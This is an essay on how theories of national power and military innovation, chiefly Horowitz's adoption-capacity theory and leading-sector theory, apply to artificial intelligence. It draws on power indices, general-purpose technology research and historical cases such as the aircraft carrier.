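# AI as a general-purpose technology in theories of state power and military innovation

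## How technology enters the measurement of national power

Scholars of international relations use the term national capability for the resources a state can turn into economic output, military force and influence, and they usually measure it relative to other states. New technology has shifted the balance of capability between states several times. Steam engines, electricity and computers changed what factories and armed forces could do, and some countries benefited far more than others. Several theories explain which countries gained and why, and scholars now apply them to artificial intelligence (AI).

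Testing such a theory requires a measure of power, and the choice of measure can determine the result. *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China* (Moyer, Meisel and Matthews, 2022) notes that some scholars hold that China has already overtaken the United States in capabilities, while others think it unlikely to do so this century.

### Measures of national capability

The most widely used measure is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. Its dataset, Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers every state from 1816 to 2022 and has six indicators: military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. A state's score for a year is the average of its shares of the world total on the six indicators. A state with 10 per cent of the world's military spending and 4 per cent of everything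 else would score (10 + 5 × 4) / 6 = 5 per cent, or 0.05. According to peacesciencer's *cow_nmc*, the documentation of a software package for conflict research, the highest scores in the data belong to the United States in 1945.

Because each share counts for a sixth of the score, one wrong number can distort it badly. The project once found that Russia's military personnel for 2000 had been mistyped as 15200 instead of 1004, and correcting the error cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05.

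None of CINC's six indicators measures technology directly. Steel and energy were reasonable proxies for industrial strength in 1900, but by the end of the century Tellis and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring national power in the postindustrial age*, were examining the suspicion that the bases of power had changed and the old indices were outdated. Today a country could lead the world in software and gain almost nothing in its CINC score, except through the energy its data centres use.

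Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, includes software as well as steel. But it can overstate the power of a poor country with a huge population, which may use most of its large GDP to feed and police its own people. The political scientist Michael Beckley therefore multiplies GDP by GDP per head, so if two economies are the same size, the one with four times as many people gets a quarter of the score. The Lowy Institute's *Economic capability 2035* (2026) uses Beckley's formula to forecast economic strength, though this measure makes up less than one per cent of the institute's overall index.

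The table shows how much the choice of measure affects a comparison of national power. Its inputs come from *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews of a 2024 book by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, with his reply. One reviewer, David Kang, argues that Japan was always too small to catch the United States, whereas China, with four times the American population, needs only a quarter of American GDP per head to draw level. Ding answers with Beckley's measure. In each row, the United States of the same period is 100, and the last row is Kang's hypothetical case.

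| | Population | GDP | GDP per head | GDP × GDP per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, early 1990s | about 50 | 71 | 85 | 60 |
| China, about 2025 | 400 | 65 | 16 | 11 |
| China with GDP equal to the US | 400 | 100 | 25 | 25 |

The China of the last row is a stronger challenger than Japan ever was by GDP, but less than half as strong by Beckley's measure. (Ding's two figures for Japan are slightly inconsistent. With half the American population, an economy 71 per cent as large implies a GDP per head of 142 per cent, so one figure probably uses market exchange rates and the other adjusts for prices. Using the same basis for both gives Japan a score of about 101 or 36, depending on the basis, and the ranking still reverses.) Kang and Ding largely agree on the facts here, but disagree about whether a large population is an asset or a burden.

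One could also try to measure the technology directly. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes a notional measure of national power in AI with four parts: total computing capacity, and separate counts of the frontier models (the most advanced AI systems) a nation has in the newest generation, in the last three generations and in all generations. The paper draws a comparison with air power, where a few aircraft of the latest generation can beat a larger fleet of old ones. The measure has the merit of being about AI, but like the steel statistics it counts equipment. A country whose data centres do trivial work would score as well as one whose firms and armed forces had reorganised around theirs.

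### From an invention to fighting power

Scholars distinguish between invention, military innovation and military effectiveness because having a technology is different from using it well. An invention is a new device or technique, such as a program that finds vehicles in satellite images. A military innovation is a major change in how an armed force organises and fights. For example, an army might disband half its scouting units, give junior officers direct access to the program's output and rewrite its artillery drill to suit. Military effectiveness is how efficiently an armed force turns its resources into fighting power. An army can buy the program without changing how it fights, and an army that reorganises around the program may fight worse than before.

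*Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) describes two ways technology affects military power. The first is direct, through better forces, and its effects can be narrow or broad. Nuclear fission gave armed forces essentially one thing, nuclear weapons, while the computer's ability to process large amounts of data helps with targeting, supply, codebreaking and much else. The second is indirect, through a more productive economy, which can build more and better equipment. As evidence that productivity matters on the battlefield, Ding and Dafoe cite Beckley's analysis of hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987, in which more economically efficient countries tended to fight more effectively, apart from any advantage of size.

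These measures capture the indirect path much better than the direct one. Suppose a technology raises output per head by 10 per cent while population stays the same. GDP rises by 10 per cent and Beckley's measure by 21 per cent (1.1 × 1.1). CINC changes only if the state also burns more energy, makes more steel or spends more on its forces. But if a technology makes artillery twice as accurate for the same money and the same number of soldiers, none of the three measures changes. Beckley's measure makes some allowance for skill by using GDP per head as a proxy for how well a state uses its resources, but this is a guess about the army based on the economy.

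### General-purpose technologies, and whether AI is one

Most inventions are too small to move a national economy. The exceptions that interest economists are general-purpose technologies, a category that Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced in 1995. In the version of the definition that Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, take from Bresnahan's later work, a technology must meet three criteria:

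1. Many industries use it.
2. It keeps improving.
3. It enables further innovation in the industries that use it.

The third criterion is the most important. An ordinary innovation raises an economy's productive capacity once, and then the gains tail off. With a general-purpose technology, the industries that use it develop their own related inventions, their demand funds improvements in the core technology, and those improvements make more inventions possible. The gains come in several rounds, but they are slow to arrive because each round needs new equipment, new skills and often a new way of organising work. Ding and Dafoe give aircraft as a contrasting case, because aircraft engines kept improving and combined well with other technologies but had too limited a range of uses to meet the first criterion.

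Whether AI qualifies as a general-purpose technology depends on its capabilities, which have changed quickly. At the end of 2026, the leading systems produce text, images and computer code on request. They also work as agents that take a goal from a user, plan the steps, operate other software and check the results. These agents often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In mathematics, AI has gone from solving competition problems to proving conjectures that had been open for generations. It controls robots less reliably than it writes code.

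*The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) applies the three criteria to such systems in the most detail. Continual improvement is the easiest of the three to establish. In 2007 a graphics chip, the kind of processor that AI relies on, cost $349 and performed 0.3 trillion operations a second. In 2024 a $299 chip performed 15.1 trillion, a 98 per cent fall in the price of a unit of computing. Better methods also halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024.

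Wide use is harder to judge. The US Census Bureau found that about 17 per cent of firms were using AI in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey had reported 88 per cent a few months earlier. Baily and colleagues attribute much of the gap to McKinsey's sample, which leans heavily towards large corporations. Use among American workers seems broad but not deep, since half had used AI at work by the end of 2025 but only 13 per cent used it daily.

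Baily and colleagues give examples of AI leading to further innovation in other industries, such as agents that handle medical paperwork and insurance claims, and a software kit from the chipmaker Nvidia that lets robot builders plug in AI models. Examples are weaker evidence than counts, and the paper claims only "suggestive evidence" that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, meets the definition of a general-purpose technology. It adds that generative AI may also be an invention in the method of invention, one that lowers the cost of research. If so, it could keep productivity growing faster for a long time, which matters a good deal in judging which of two countries will pull ahead.

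Other economists differ mainly in how firmly they classify AI as a general-purpose technology. An OECD working paper, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, finds "considerable potential" and notes that the productivity gains may not be immediate. *AI and the Economy* (2026) states without qualification that AI satisfies all three conditions. That claim is safe for improvement and probably right for the other two conditions, though somewhat stronger than the evidence for them supports. Most people use AI only occasionally, so it has not yet reorganised very much.

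### Recognising one in advance

Ding argues that power shifts towards the state that spreads a general-purpose technology through its economy fastest. Daniel Drezner, another reviewer of Ding's book, objects that if nobody can tell which technologies are general-purpose until they have already transformed everything, the category explains the past but gives no guidance about the present. Perhaps green technology will turn out to be more widely used than AI, in which case a government that had trained a generation of AI engineers would have built the wrong institutions.

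The objection has merit because the three criteria describe a technology's whole history. Early attempts to apply them depended on hindsight. *Uncovering GPTS with Patent Data* (Hall and Trajtenberg, 2004) used three million US patents granted between 1967 and 1999 and the citations they received up to 2002, and a patent needs years to collect citations. Goldfarb and colleagues say that most such studies need more than a decade of data, by which time it is too late to act on the answer.

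Ding concedes that nobody can forecast general-purpose technologies with perfect precision, but replies that scholars have found ways to identify them before their full effects arrive. The main example is *Mapping General Purpose Technologies with Patent Data* (Petralia 2020), which quantifies each criterion without waiting for citations. It measures scope for improvement by the growth rate of patenting. To measure range of use, a program searches all patents for a technology's vocabulary and records the variety of products and processes in which it appears. The paper measures how well a technology combines with others by how often its claims appear in the same patents as claims from other fields.

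Petralia tested the indicators on electrical technology in the early twentieth century and on computers and communications, which economists already agreed were general-purpose technologies. The indicators succeeded in these cases, but that doesn't show how often they would also have picked out technologies that never became general-purpose.

Goldfarb and colleagues come closer to a fair test because they studied technologies whose eventual importance was not yet known. They searched job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 on more than 40,000 online job boards for 21 such technologies, including 3D printing, blockchain and quantum computing. For each technology, they measured how evenly the advertisements were spread across industries, the number and share that were for research jobs, and how evenly those research jobs were spread. The results agreed closely with Petralia's patent measures and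 helped predict later changes in them. Machine learning, the technique behind current AI, ranked at or near the top on all four measures, as did a cluster of related data technologies.

The advertisements end in October 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT, so the method identified the right candidate early in the case that matters most here. Drezner's objection is therefore too strong as it stands, but it still has some force. Goldfarb and colleagues rank technologies but set no threshold for calling one general-purpose. They acknowledge that their method cannot definitively establish which technologies are general-purpose, and that it might miss one, such as quantum computing, that is too new to be widely used. Job advertisements also follow fashion. The ranking also doesn't show when the economic benefits will arrive. By Ding's own account, they may come decades after the technology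 appears, and it is hard for a ministry to stay committed for that long.

### The common form of the theories

The theories that follow differ greatly in detail but share a basic structure. A technology becomes available, and institutions, from an army's general staff to a country's engineering schools, convert it into output or fighting power. Some do this better than others, and the result is a change in relative power. Roughly, if a state has an amount T of a technology and its institutions convert it at a rate c, the state gains c × T, and it pulls ahead only if this product is larger than its rival's. AI enters this formula in the same way as steam or electricity, on the assumption that it does what its holder intends.

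The theories disagree mostly about whether the technology available to a state (T) or its capacity to adopt that technology (c) matters more. If a technology crosses borders quickly, T is much the same everywhere, and any advantage comes from c. Adoption-capacity theory attributes c to the armed forces' money and willingness to reorganise, while diffusion theory attributes it to the wider economy, above all the supply of engineers. Leading-sector theory emphasises T because it holds that one country can keep a new industry largely to itself for long enough to profit. Power transition theory starts with a change in relative power already under way and seeks to explain when a challenger's growth leads to war.

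## Adoption-capacity theory: money and organisational change

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, developed adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) to explain why some armed forces adopt a new way of fighting while others, often richer ones, fail to. He argues that a state gains from a major military innovation only if it can both pay for it and make the changes it requires in how the armed forces recruit, train, promote and fight. Horowitz says much less about why a state would want an innovation, and his critics have concentrated on that gap.

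### How Horowitz measures cost and disruption

Horowitz's account begins at what he calls the demonstration point, when a first mover shows other states roughly what an innovation can do. For nuclear weapons, this was the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*. The first mover is whoever first uses the innovation to full effect, even if someone else invented the technology. Other states can then copy the innovation, look for a way to counter it, rely on an ally for protection or stay out of the competition.

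An innovation's financial intensity is the money and materials needed to adopt it. It depends mainly on the cost of each unit of hardware and is lower for technologies that also have civilian uses, because private investors pay for much of their development.

The organisational side is harder to measure. Horowitz's article *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, published the same year as the book, defines organisational capital as the part of military strength that comes from doctrine, education and training. An armed force has plenty of it if it defines its central task broadly, spends money on experiments and is young. His example of a narrowly defined task is the US Army in Vietnam, whose commanders treated overwhelming firepower as the job itself, measured progress by counting enemy bodies, and had great trouble learning counterinsurgency. Horowitz uses internal documents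 to judge how a force defines its task, and budgets to measure its spending on experiments. He counts age as the number of years since the state last changed its regime or lost a major war, because he reasons that long-settled organisations fill up with people whose rank depends on the existing methods.

Horowitz estimates how much organisational capital an innovation requires by looking at how much the first mover had. The reviewer for the Yale Review of International Studies sees a risk of circularity, because the concept is so loose that an analyst could easily infer a state's capacity from its success. Horowitz was aware of this risk and insists on measuring capacity just before the innovation appears. This addresses the problem for the states that come later, but the estimate of what the innovation requires still rests on the first mover's success alone.

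### What the four combinations predict

The more money or organisational change an innovation requires, the more slowly it spreads between states and the less likely any given state is to attempt it. The first mover's advantage lasts as long as its monopoly. Latecomers find adoption easier once others have worked out how to do it, and they may have less to scrap. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz finds this in the battleship race before the First World War. Dreadnoughts outclassed all earlier battleships, so Germany, which had no large old fleet to rebuild or abandon, gained on Britain after a period of inferiority.

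Each of the two requirements can be high or low, which gives four cases. The table follows *Emerging Technology + International Security* (Lin-Greenberg, 2024), a set of MIT lecture slides.

| Money | Organisational change | International diffusion | Effect on power | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Fast | Small and brief | Chemical weapons |
| High | Low | Medium | Favours existing powers; shorter first-mover advantage | Nuclear weapons |
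| Low | High | Medium | Threatens existing powers; longer first-mover advantage | Blitzkrieg, suicide bombing |
| High | High | Slow | Large, lasting disruption; longer first-mover advantage | Carrier warfare |

When an innovation is cheap and easy to absorb, it spreads quickly and no state stays ahead. Nuclear weapons widened the gap between the major powers and the rest because they were expensive, even a crude bomb is enormously powerful, and an armed force needs little reorganisation to use one. They have become easier to acquire as knowledge has spread, and a state can build up a programme gradually. But cost only partly explains which states have them. As the Yale Review of International Studies points out, North Korea built a bomb with one of the world's poorest economies, while Japan, though far richer, has not built one.

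A cheap but disruptive innovation is the worst case for a dominant military power, since its wealth gives it little advantage and its experience makes it harder to adapt. Before the Battle of France in 1940, the British and French had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, much as the Germans did, but the Germans had worked out a new way of using them together.

### The aircraft carrier

The Royal Navy introduced the first aircraft carrier, HMS *Furious*, in 1918. The navy was also the best in the world at fighting with battleships, and its officers valued the carrier mainly because its aircraft could spot for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies came to treat the carrier as a mobile airfield whose planes could attack the enemy directly, which transformed naval warfare. In December 1941, Japanese naval aircraft sank two of Britain's most powerful ships off Malaya.

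In most navies, battleship admirals had to approve the shift to aircraft carriers, which made their own experience less valuable. Britain also faced a bureaucratic obstacle, according to Scharre (2026), an essay on how AI and drones are eroding American military superiority. The British had put naval aviation under the Royal Air Force instead of the navy, which slowed naval aviation's development even though British aircraft technology was among the most advanced.

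Carrier warfare was hard to copy even for states that understood it. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, his first full application of the theory to AI, Horowitz (2018) notes that the Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed, and that China, after two decades of work, was only starting to become competent. Buying a carrier does not give its crew the skill to launch and recover aircraft at sea while coordinating with the rest of the fleet. Most other states preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles.

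The case fits the theory well, though less neatly than this summary suggests. One objection, published in the *Yale Review of International Studies*, is that Horowitz counts adoption as successful only if a navy has something close to an American carrier group, which excludes France's smaller *Charles de Gaulle*. By a lower standard, carrier warfare would look much less exclusive. The age indicator also doesn't explain why the Americans overtook the British, because by 1918 neither country had changed its regime or lost a major war for more than a century, so the explanation rests almost entirely on the Royal Navy's attachment to the battleship.

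Strategic need is another possible explanation. Horowitz's later essay *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power* says that the American and Japanese navies saw the carrier differently partly because they needed to project power across the Pacific. That need gave them a reason to want carriers, regardless of their ability to absorb them.

### Suicide bombing and the question of motive

Suicide bombing allows a statistical test of the theory, because there are hundreds of terrorist groups and only a handful of navies. The tactic costs little, but its organisational demands are much heavier. Horowitz cites a common estimate of $150 per bomb. A group also has to find people willing to kill themselves, replace its training in how to avoid capture, and accept the loss of members it may have spent years preparing.

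The theory therefore predicts that young groups will adopt suicide attacks and established ones will struggle to. Hezbollah launched its first suicide attack in 1982, the year it formed. Al-Qaeda, still young and without settled methods, sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah before it bombed two American embassies in East Africa in 1998. The Palestine Liberation Organization, the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which were older and more experienced, failed to adopt the tactic in the short and medium term. In data covering 1968 to 2006, Horowitz found that very young religious groups were likely to adopt it and that the likelihood fell sharply with age.

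Andrea and Mauro Gilli reanalysed the data on suicide bombing. In *The spread of military innovations*, they argue that the case does not support adoption-capacity theory and that an explanation also has to consider a group's tactical incentives. Their 2015 reply to Horowitz, *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz's Adoption Capacity and the Spread of Suicide Bombing*, sets out the dispute in more detail.

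One objection to Horowitz's analysis concerns how he measured a group's age. He subtracted the year it was founded from 2006, so a group that existed only in 1983 has an age of 23 and a group that existed only in 2005 has an age of 1, although neither had time to become bureaucratic. The variable records when a group formed rather than how long it existed. Of the 41 groups in the data that used suicide attacks, 18 formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the tactic was already widely known. Horowitz answered that the founding date is the right measure, because the theory's central prediction is that groups formed before the tactic's debut will be slower to adopt it. This is a reasonable defence of the coding, but it doesn't show whether the later groups were more flexible or simply formed when the tactic was already familiar.

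The other main objection is about motive. Only 41 of the 233 groups ever used suicide attacks. Horowitz assumed that all of them, facing destruction, would be interested in a tactic that seemed to work, so he in effect counted the other 192 as unable to adopt it. Gilli and Gilli suggest instead that groups turn to suicide attacks when an enemy's forces are too strong for ordinary methods. They measured the strength of those forces by the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers. Groups facing more heavily mechanised armies were more likely to use suicide attacks, and once the analysis controlled for mechanisation, the theory's organisational variable was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine models. They also found that about 77 per cent of suicide attacks were against security or political targets, which governments usually protect.

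Horowitz replied that most suicide attacks are on fixed targets, which armoured vehicles don't necessarily protect, and that the vehicle data stop in 2001, before the decade when suicide attacks were most common. Both points are fair, and the number of armoured vehicles is a crude measure of how well a country protects fixed targets. But the objection about motive doesn't depend on that measure. A study that leaves out the desire to adopt can't distinguish inability from lack of interest. Gilli and Gilli don't dismiss organisational obstacles in general, since their own research found that these slow the spread of drone warfare. They have shown that suicide bombing is weaker evidence for adoption-capacity theory than Horowitz thought, and that the theory needs to be paired with one that explains why actors want to adopt an innovation.

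### Applying the theory to AI

Horowitz's theory concerns mature innovations, and by 2018 no armed force had reorganised around AI. He therefore treated AI as a general-purpose technology that might enable several military innovations. He limited the analysis to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and asked how much they would cost, where they would come from and whose jobs they would disrupt.

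AI complicates the question of cost because it is software that takes a great deal of hardware to create. Horowitz gives the example of the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone that a pilot flies remotely. An autonomous version would look the same from the outside, but an algorithm would fly it. That algorithm would be expensive to train, but it would need far less computing power to run and would be easy to copy. Many countries can train their own algorithms if computing becomes cheap, but most will have to buy, borrow or steal them if it stays expensive.

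The cost of using AI widely now favours rich states more than Horowitz expected. Language models and AI agents need substantial computing power every time someone uses them, so an armed force that obtains a capable model for free may still be unable to run it on a large scale. The financial requirement for AI therefore has two parts, obtaining a capable model and using it widely. Scharre compares computing power to manufacturing capacity in the industrial age. According to an essay in Foreign Affairs, American firms control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about ten per cent.

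A technology's origin affects how quickly it spreads. In the nineteenth century, demand for fast freight led companies to build dense railway networks in many countries, so no army could keep the military benefits to itself. Stealth technology, which makes aircraft hard to detect, has no commercial market, and other states have found it very hard to copy. AI in general looks much more like the railways, but some of its military uses may be closer to stealth, because no company needs software that directs a battle.

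Some uses of AI also threaten the people who run an armed force. Project Maven, an American programme that uses algorithms to analyse drone video, was relatively easy to accept because it didn't threaten high-status military careers. Replacing crewed aircraft with swarms of drones would be much harder for an air force led by fighter pilots to accept. Horowitz saw a warning sign in the US Navy's handling of the X-47B, an experimental drone that could autonomously take off from an aircraft carrier and land on it. The Navy funded the MQ-25, a drone that refuels crewed planes, instead of developing the X-47B into an advanced armed aircraft.

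### Two scenarios for AI

In the first of Horowitz's two scenarios, AI spreads rapidly and narrows the gaps between states, a levelling effect that Ding and Dafoe dispute. The scenario requires military systems to use much the same algorithms as civilian ones, and computing to be cheap enough for firms in many countries to follow the leaders. Companies then spread the technology through their products, publications and open-source software. Many countries compete, as they did in steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century, and first-mover advantages rarely last. If everyone's systems are about equally good, armed forces may try to win by having more of them.

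In the second scenario, AI spreads slowly and early leaders keep their advantage. The most important systems come from military research and take secret information or vast computing power to build. Armed forces also have to protect them against jamming, hacking and deception in ways that civilian products don't need. Horowitz's main example is software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed. Few countries could copy such a system, so power would shift among the United States, China and Russia without reaching many others.

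Today's leader can fall behind even if a technology spreads slowly, because an armed force can invent a system that is hard to copy and then fail to reorganise around it, as the Royal Navy did with the carrier. Armed forces can also remain unequal when a technology spreads quickly, since some may use the same software much better than others.

Horowitz did not choose between the scenarios in 2018. In his later essay, written during the coronavirus pandemic, he in effect treated them as two groups of applications that could exist side by side. He expected most military AI to have commercial roots and to give only limited first-mover advantages, while a smaller number of specialised systems could give much larger ones.

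Different uses of AI fall into different cells of the table of four combinations. Software that sorts drone video is fairly cheap and causes little disruption, so it should spread fast and change the balance of power only slightly. Drone swarms are cheap but disruptive, the combination that threatens established powers. Battle-management systems are probably both expensive and disruptive. A very expensive model that staff officers can use within their existing routines would favour rich states. These placements are rough, but they are better than a single prediction for AI as a whole.

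### From AI invention to AI adoption

Horowitz's emphasis has moved steadily towards adoption. In a talk summarised by NSI (2020), he argued that the main obstacles to military innovation are often more organisational than financial or technological. He also said adoption can go wrong when people refuse to rely on a machine that works, or when they trust one too much, as he thought happened in 2003 when American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

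Horowitz worked on new technologies at the Pentagon from about 2022 to 2024. In *Are We Ready?*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview recorded in autumn 2025, he argued that war had already entered an era of "precise mass". Commercial manufacturing and cheap guidance systems now let almost any country, and some armed groups, make accurate weapons in large numbers without the most advanced AI. His example was the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that attacked ships in the Red Sea with drones costing perhaps $20,000 each, while the US Navy used $2 million missiles to stop them.

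He expected AI itself to change war even more, but through a long competition rather than a single decisive breakthrough. He said first-mover advantages are largest when each unit is expensive and only armed forces would build the technology. Neither condition holds for most AI, so a state that falls behind has time to catch up. He had been less confident in an essay from the pandemic, where he allowed that a general AI system able to work across many fields might give its inventor a substantial advantage. Asked to grade the Pentagon's progress with new technology, he gave it between a C+ and a B−. By February 2026 he and the researcher Lauren Kahn were writing about the consequences of faster adoption, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* for the Council on Foreign Relations.

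Scharre's 2026 essay makes a similar case with newer evidence. Chinese models trail the leading American ones by only a few months, partly because Chinese firms train their models on the outputs of American ones. Scharre expects every armed force and armed group to have access to capable AI tools, and the advantage to go to whoever learns to use them first. In support, he cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle's study of land wars from 1956 to 1992, which found that the technological gap between opponents averaged less than three years. If opponents in most wars have roughly equal technology, something else must usually decide who wins.

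### Who stands to gain

The United States can afford almost any military use of AI. The theory predicts that it will do well with expensive systems that fit its existing organisation, and that it is most at risk from cheap ones that disrupt it. Drones look like an early example of the second kind. Ukraine makes about four million a year, while the US Army is buying about 50,000, even though the American economy is 140 times larger. Scharre blames a procurement system that usually buys small numbers of costly weapons, and the lack of a domestic industry that can make drones cheaply.

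Motive also matters here, because Ukraine is fighting for its survival. Scharre recalls that the Pentagon took years to respond properly to roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, then fielded 10,000 armoured vehicles in about a year and a half once the defence secretary, Robert Gates, made them a priority in 2007. Adoption capacity seems to depend partly on urgency, so measuring it in peacetime may understate what a state could do in a war.

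China gains in the rapid scenario because it can follow closely behind American firms. It could also gain in the slow one. Horowitz worried that Chinese forces might develop battle-management algorithms faster, or be more willing to use them, and so shift the balance of power in the Asia-Pacific. But Gilli and Gilli later argued that modern weapons depend on such a complex industrial base that imitation is getting harder and first-mover advantages may be growing, as The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property* (2019) reports. Their argument is more persuasive for complete weapons systems than for AI models, which Chinese firms have copied or matched quickly.

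Horowitz's indicators do not establish whether the Chinese or American armed forces are more adaptable. His age measure dates the Chinese forces from the 1949 revolution and the American forces from the defeat in Vietnam, or from 2021 if Afghanistan counts as a major war. By this measure, the American forces are younger and more flexible, though Horowitz considers them most at risk of complacency. The other two indicators might give a different answer, but they require internal documents and budget details that China does not readily publish.

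Middle powers do best if AI spreads rapidly. Australia, Canada, Israel and Singapore have money and skilled workers but few potential soldiers, so machines that replace people are especially valuable to them. If AI spread slowly, they would depend on what a larger ally was willing to share.

Armed groups can also benefit from cheap technologies, particularly if they are young and have no settled way of fighting. They can download capable AI models they could never afford to train. But they can't easily obtain large amounts of computing power, and the history of suicide bombing suggests that many would not adopt a new tactic even if they could.

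Several of these predictions depend on how quickly AI spreads, which is becoming harder to predict from its commercial origin. Anthropic and OpenAI have delayed the release of some models because the models could carry out cyberattacks. Scharre thinks that such restrictions, together with measures against copying, might extend an American lead from three months to 18. A technology can thus come from private firms and still spread slowly for a while, and neither of Horowitz's scenarios covers this combination. The theory also gives no rule for deciding whether 18 months is long enough to matter, which depends on whether the armed forces can reorganise in that time.

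It is also unclear whether AI has reached its demonstration point. The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in its 2026 war on Iran and used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and plan strikes, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). This use of AI was large-scale, but it seems mostly to have sped up work that targeting staffs already did. Horowitz estimates an innovation's organisational requirements from its first mover, so his method cannot produce an estimate for AI until an armed force has reorganised around it and shown that the new arrangement works.

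## Leading-sector theory: the gains from being first

Horowitz expects most states to acquire military AI eventually, and asks which of them will use it well. Leading-sector theory, which is older, concerns an earlier stage, when only one country has the technology. A leading sector is a new, fast-growing industry, such as cotton in the 1780s or cars in the 1920s. According to the theory, the country that dominates such an industry earns early profits large enough to lift its whole economy and pay for its power. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that American policymakers reasoned this way in the 1980s, when they feared that Japan would overtake the United States through consumer electronics and semiconductors.

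### The product cycle

The theory's mechanism comes from business economics. In *International Investment and International Trade in the Product Cycle*, Vernon (1966) tried to explain trade patterns that the usual comparison of national costs explained poorly. He assumed that firms in all rich countries had equal access to science but different customers. Americans earned about twice as much as Western Europeans, and American labour was expensive. A firm in the United States would therefore be the first to notice that people might buy a washing machine instead of paying a laundress.

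Kurth (1979), in *The political consequences of the product cycle*, divides what happens next into four phases:

1. **Invention and home sales.** A firm launches the product in the hope of what Vernon calls a "monopoly windfall". It manufactures at home even if wages are lower elsewhere, because the design keeps changing and managers need to be near customers and suppliers. With few competitors, small differences in cost hardly matter.
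2. **Export.** The home market fills up and the firm sells abroad, first to countries with similar incomes.
3. **Production abroad.** The design settles down, mass production becomes possible and cost starts to matter. The firm builds a foreign factory once that is cheaper than making the goods at home and shipping them. Vernon thought firms usually moved out of fear, because local rivals and governments were threatening to replace the imports.
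4. **Imitation and decline.** Foreign factories with cheaper labour export the product back to the country that invented it, where production shrinks.

Vernon's evidence included office machinery, which American firms repeatedly introduced and exported and the United States later imported. He limited his hypothesis to products that save labour or appeal to people with high incomes. Kurth found much the same life cycle in textiles, steel and cars. He thought the inventing country would keep an edge over foreign competitors for about ten years, perhaps as long as a generation.

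### From firms to great powers

The political scientist Robert Gilpin extended the cycle to whole national economies in a 1975 book on American multinational companies. Kirkus Reviews summarised the book as arguing that corporate investment abroad brings quick profits but undermines the investing country's strength at home. Gilpin (1981), in *War and Change in World Politics*, made this part of a general account of how dominant states rise and decline, in which innovations cluster in one country for a time and then appear elsewhere. Steam power, iron and textiles made Britain the centre of the world economy; electrical goods, steel and chemicals raised Germany; and cars, electronics and petrochemicals did the same for the United States.

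Gilpin gives several reasons why leaders decline. Every innovation eventually stops producing growth, so a leader that does not find another slows down. Meanwhile, it has to pay for armed forces, allies and the upkeep of the international order, and its citizens expect to consume more as they get richer. Both kinds of spending leave less for investment. Rivals also copy the leader's techniques, and can adopt the best-tested version without paying for the failed experiments or scrapping old factories. Gilpin thinks states can slow this process but can't prevent it, although societies sometimes renew themselves, as Britain did several times before its decline in the late nineteenth century. He offers his account as a plausible reading of history that he has not tested.

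Modelski and Thompson (1996) gave the theory its most regular form in *Leading Sectors and World Powers*. They connected it to Kondratieff waves, supposed swings in economic growth lasting 40 to 60 years, which they traced back to tenth-century China. Many economists doubt that such waves exist. In Thompson's later summary, *Energy, K-Waves, Lead Economies, and Their Interpretation/Implications* (2012), a single lead economy monopolises each burst of radical innovation and has at least two bursts. The first makes it the leading economy and upsets the existing order, which encourages a major war. The lead economy uses its profits to organise the winning coalition and comes out of the war with a second burst of innovation, while the other combatants are exhausted and only catch up later.

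The most recent part of Thompson's scheme looks like this, with the years of fastest growth in brackets:

| Lead economy | First burst | Second burst |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Cotton and iron (1763–1792) | Railways and steam (1815–1850) |
| United States | Steel, chemicals and electronics (1873–1914) | Motor vehicles, aviation and electronics (1945–1973) |
| United States again? | Information industries (2000–2030) | Unknown (2050–2080) |

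Thompson reports that, in his statistical work with Rafael Reuveny, growth in the leading sectors drove the lead economy's overall growth. The lead economy's growth raised growth in the rest of the world, and this growth abroad then held back the leader. These results fit the theory, but they depend on choosing the right sectors and the right leader, which is difficult even in hindsight. For example, Gilpin credits steel, chemicals and electrical goods with the rise of Germany, while Thompson lists nearly the same industries under the United States.

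Leading-sector theory holds that a state becomes dominant through a "near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors", as Drezner puts it in a passage quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*. The new industry must be large enough to affect the national economy, one country must make most of the important innovations, and rivals must take long enough to copy them for the profits to accumulate. Ding disputes this reading of the industrial revolutions.

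### Frontier models as the prize

Leading-sector theory implies that a state benefits most from AI by leading in frontier models, and that how many ordinary firms use AI matters much less. A government that accepts the theory will spend heavily on the few companies at the frontier and try to keep their innovations from rivals by restricting exports of advanced chips and guarding research secrets.

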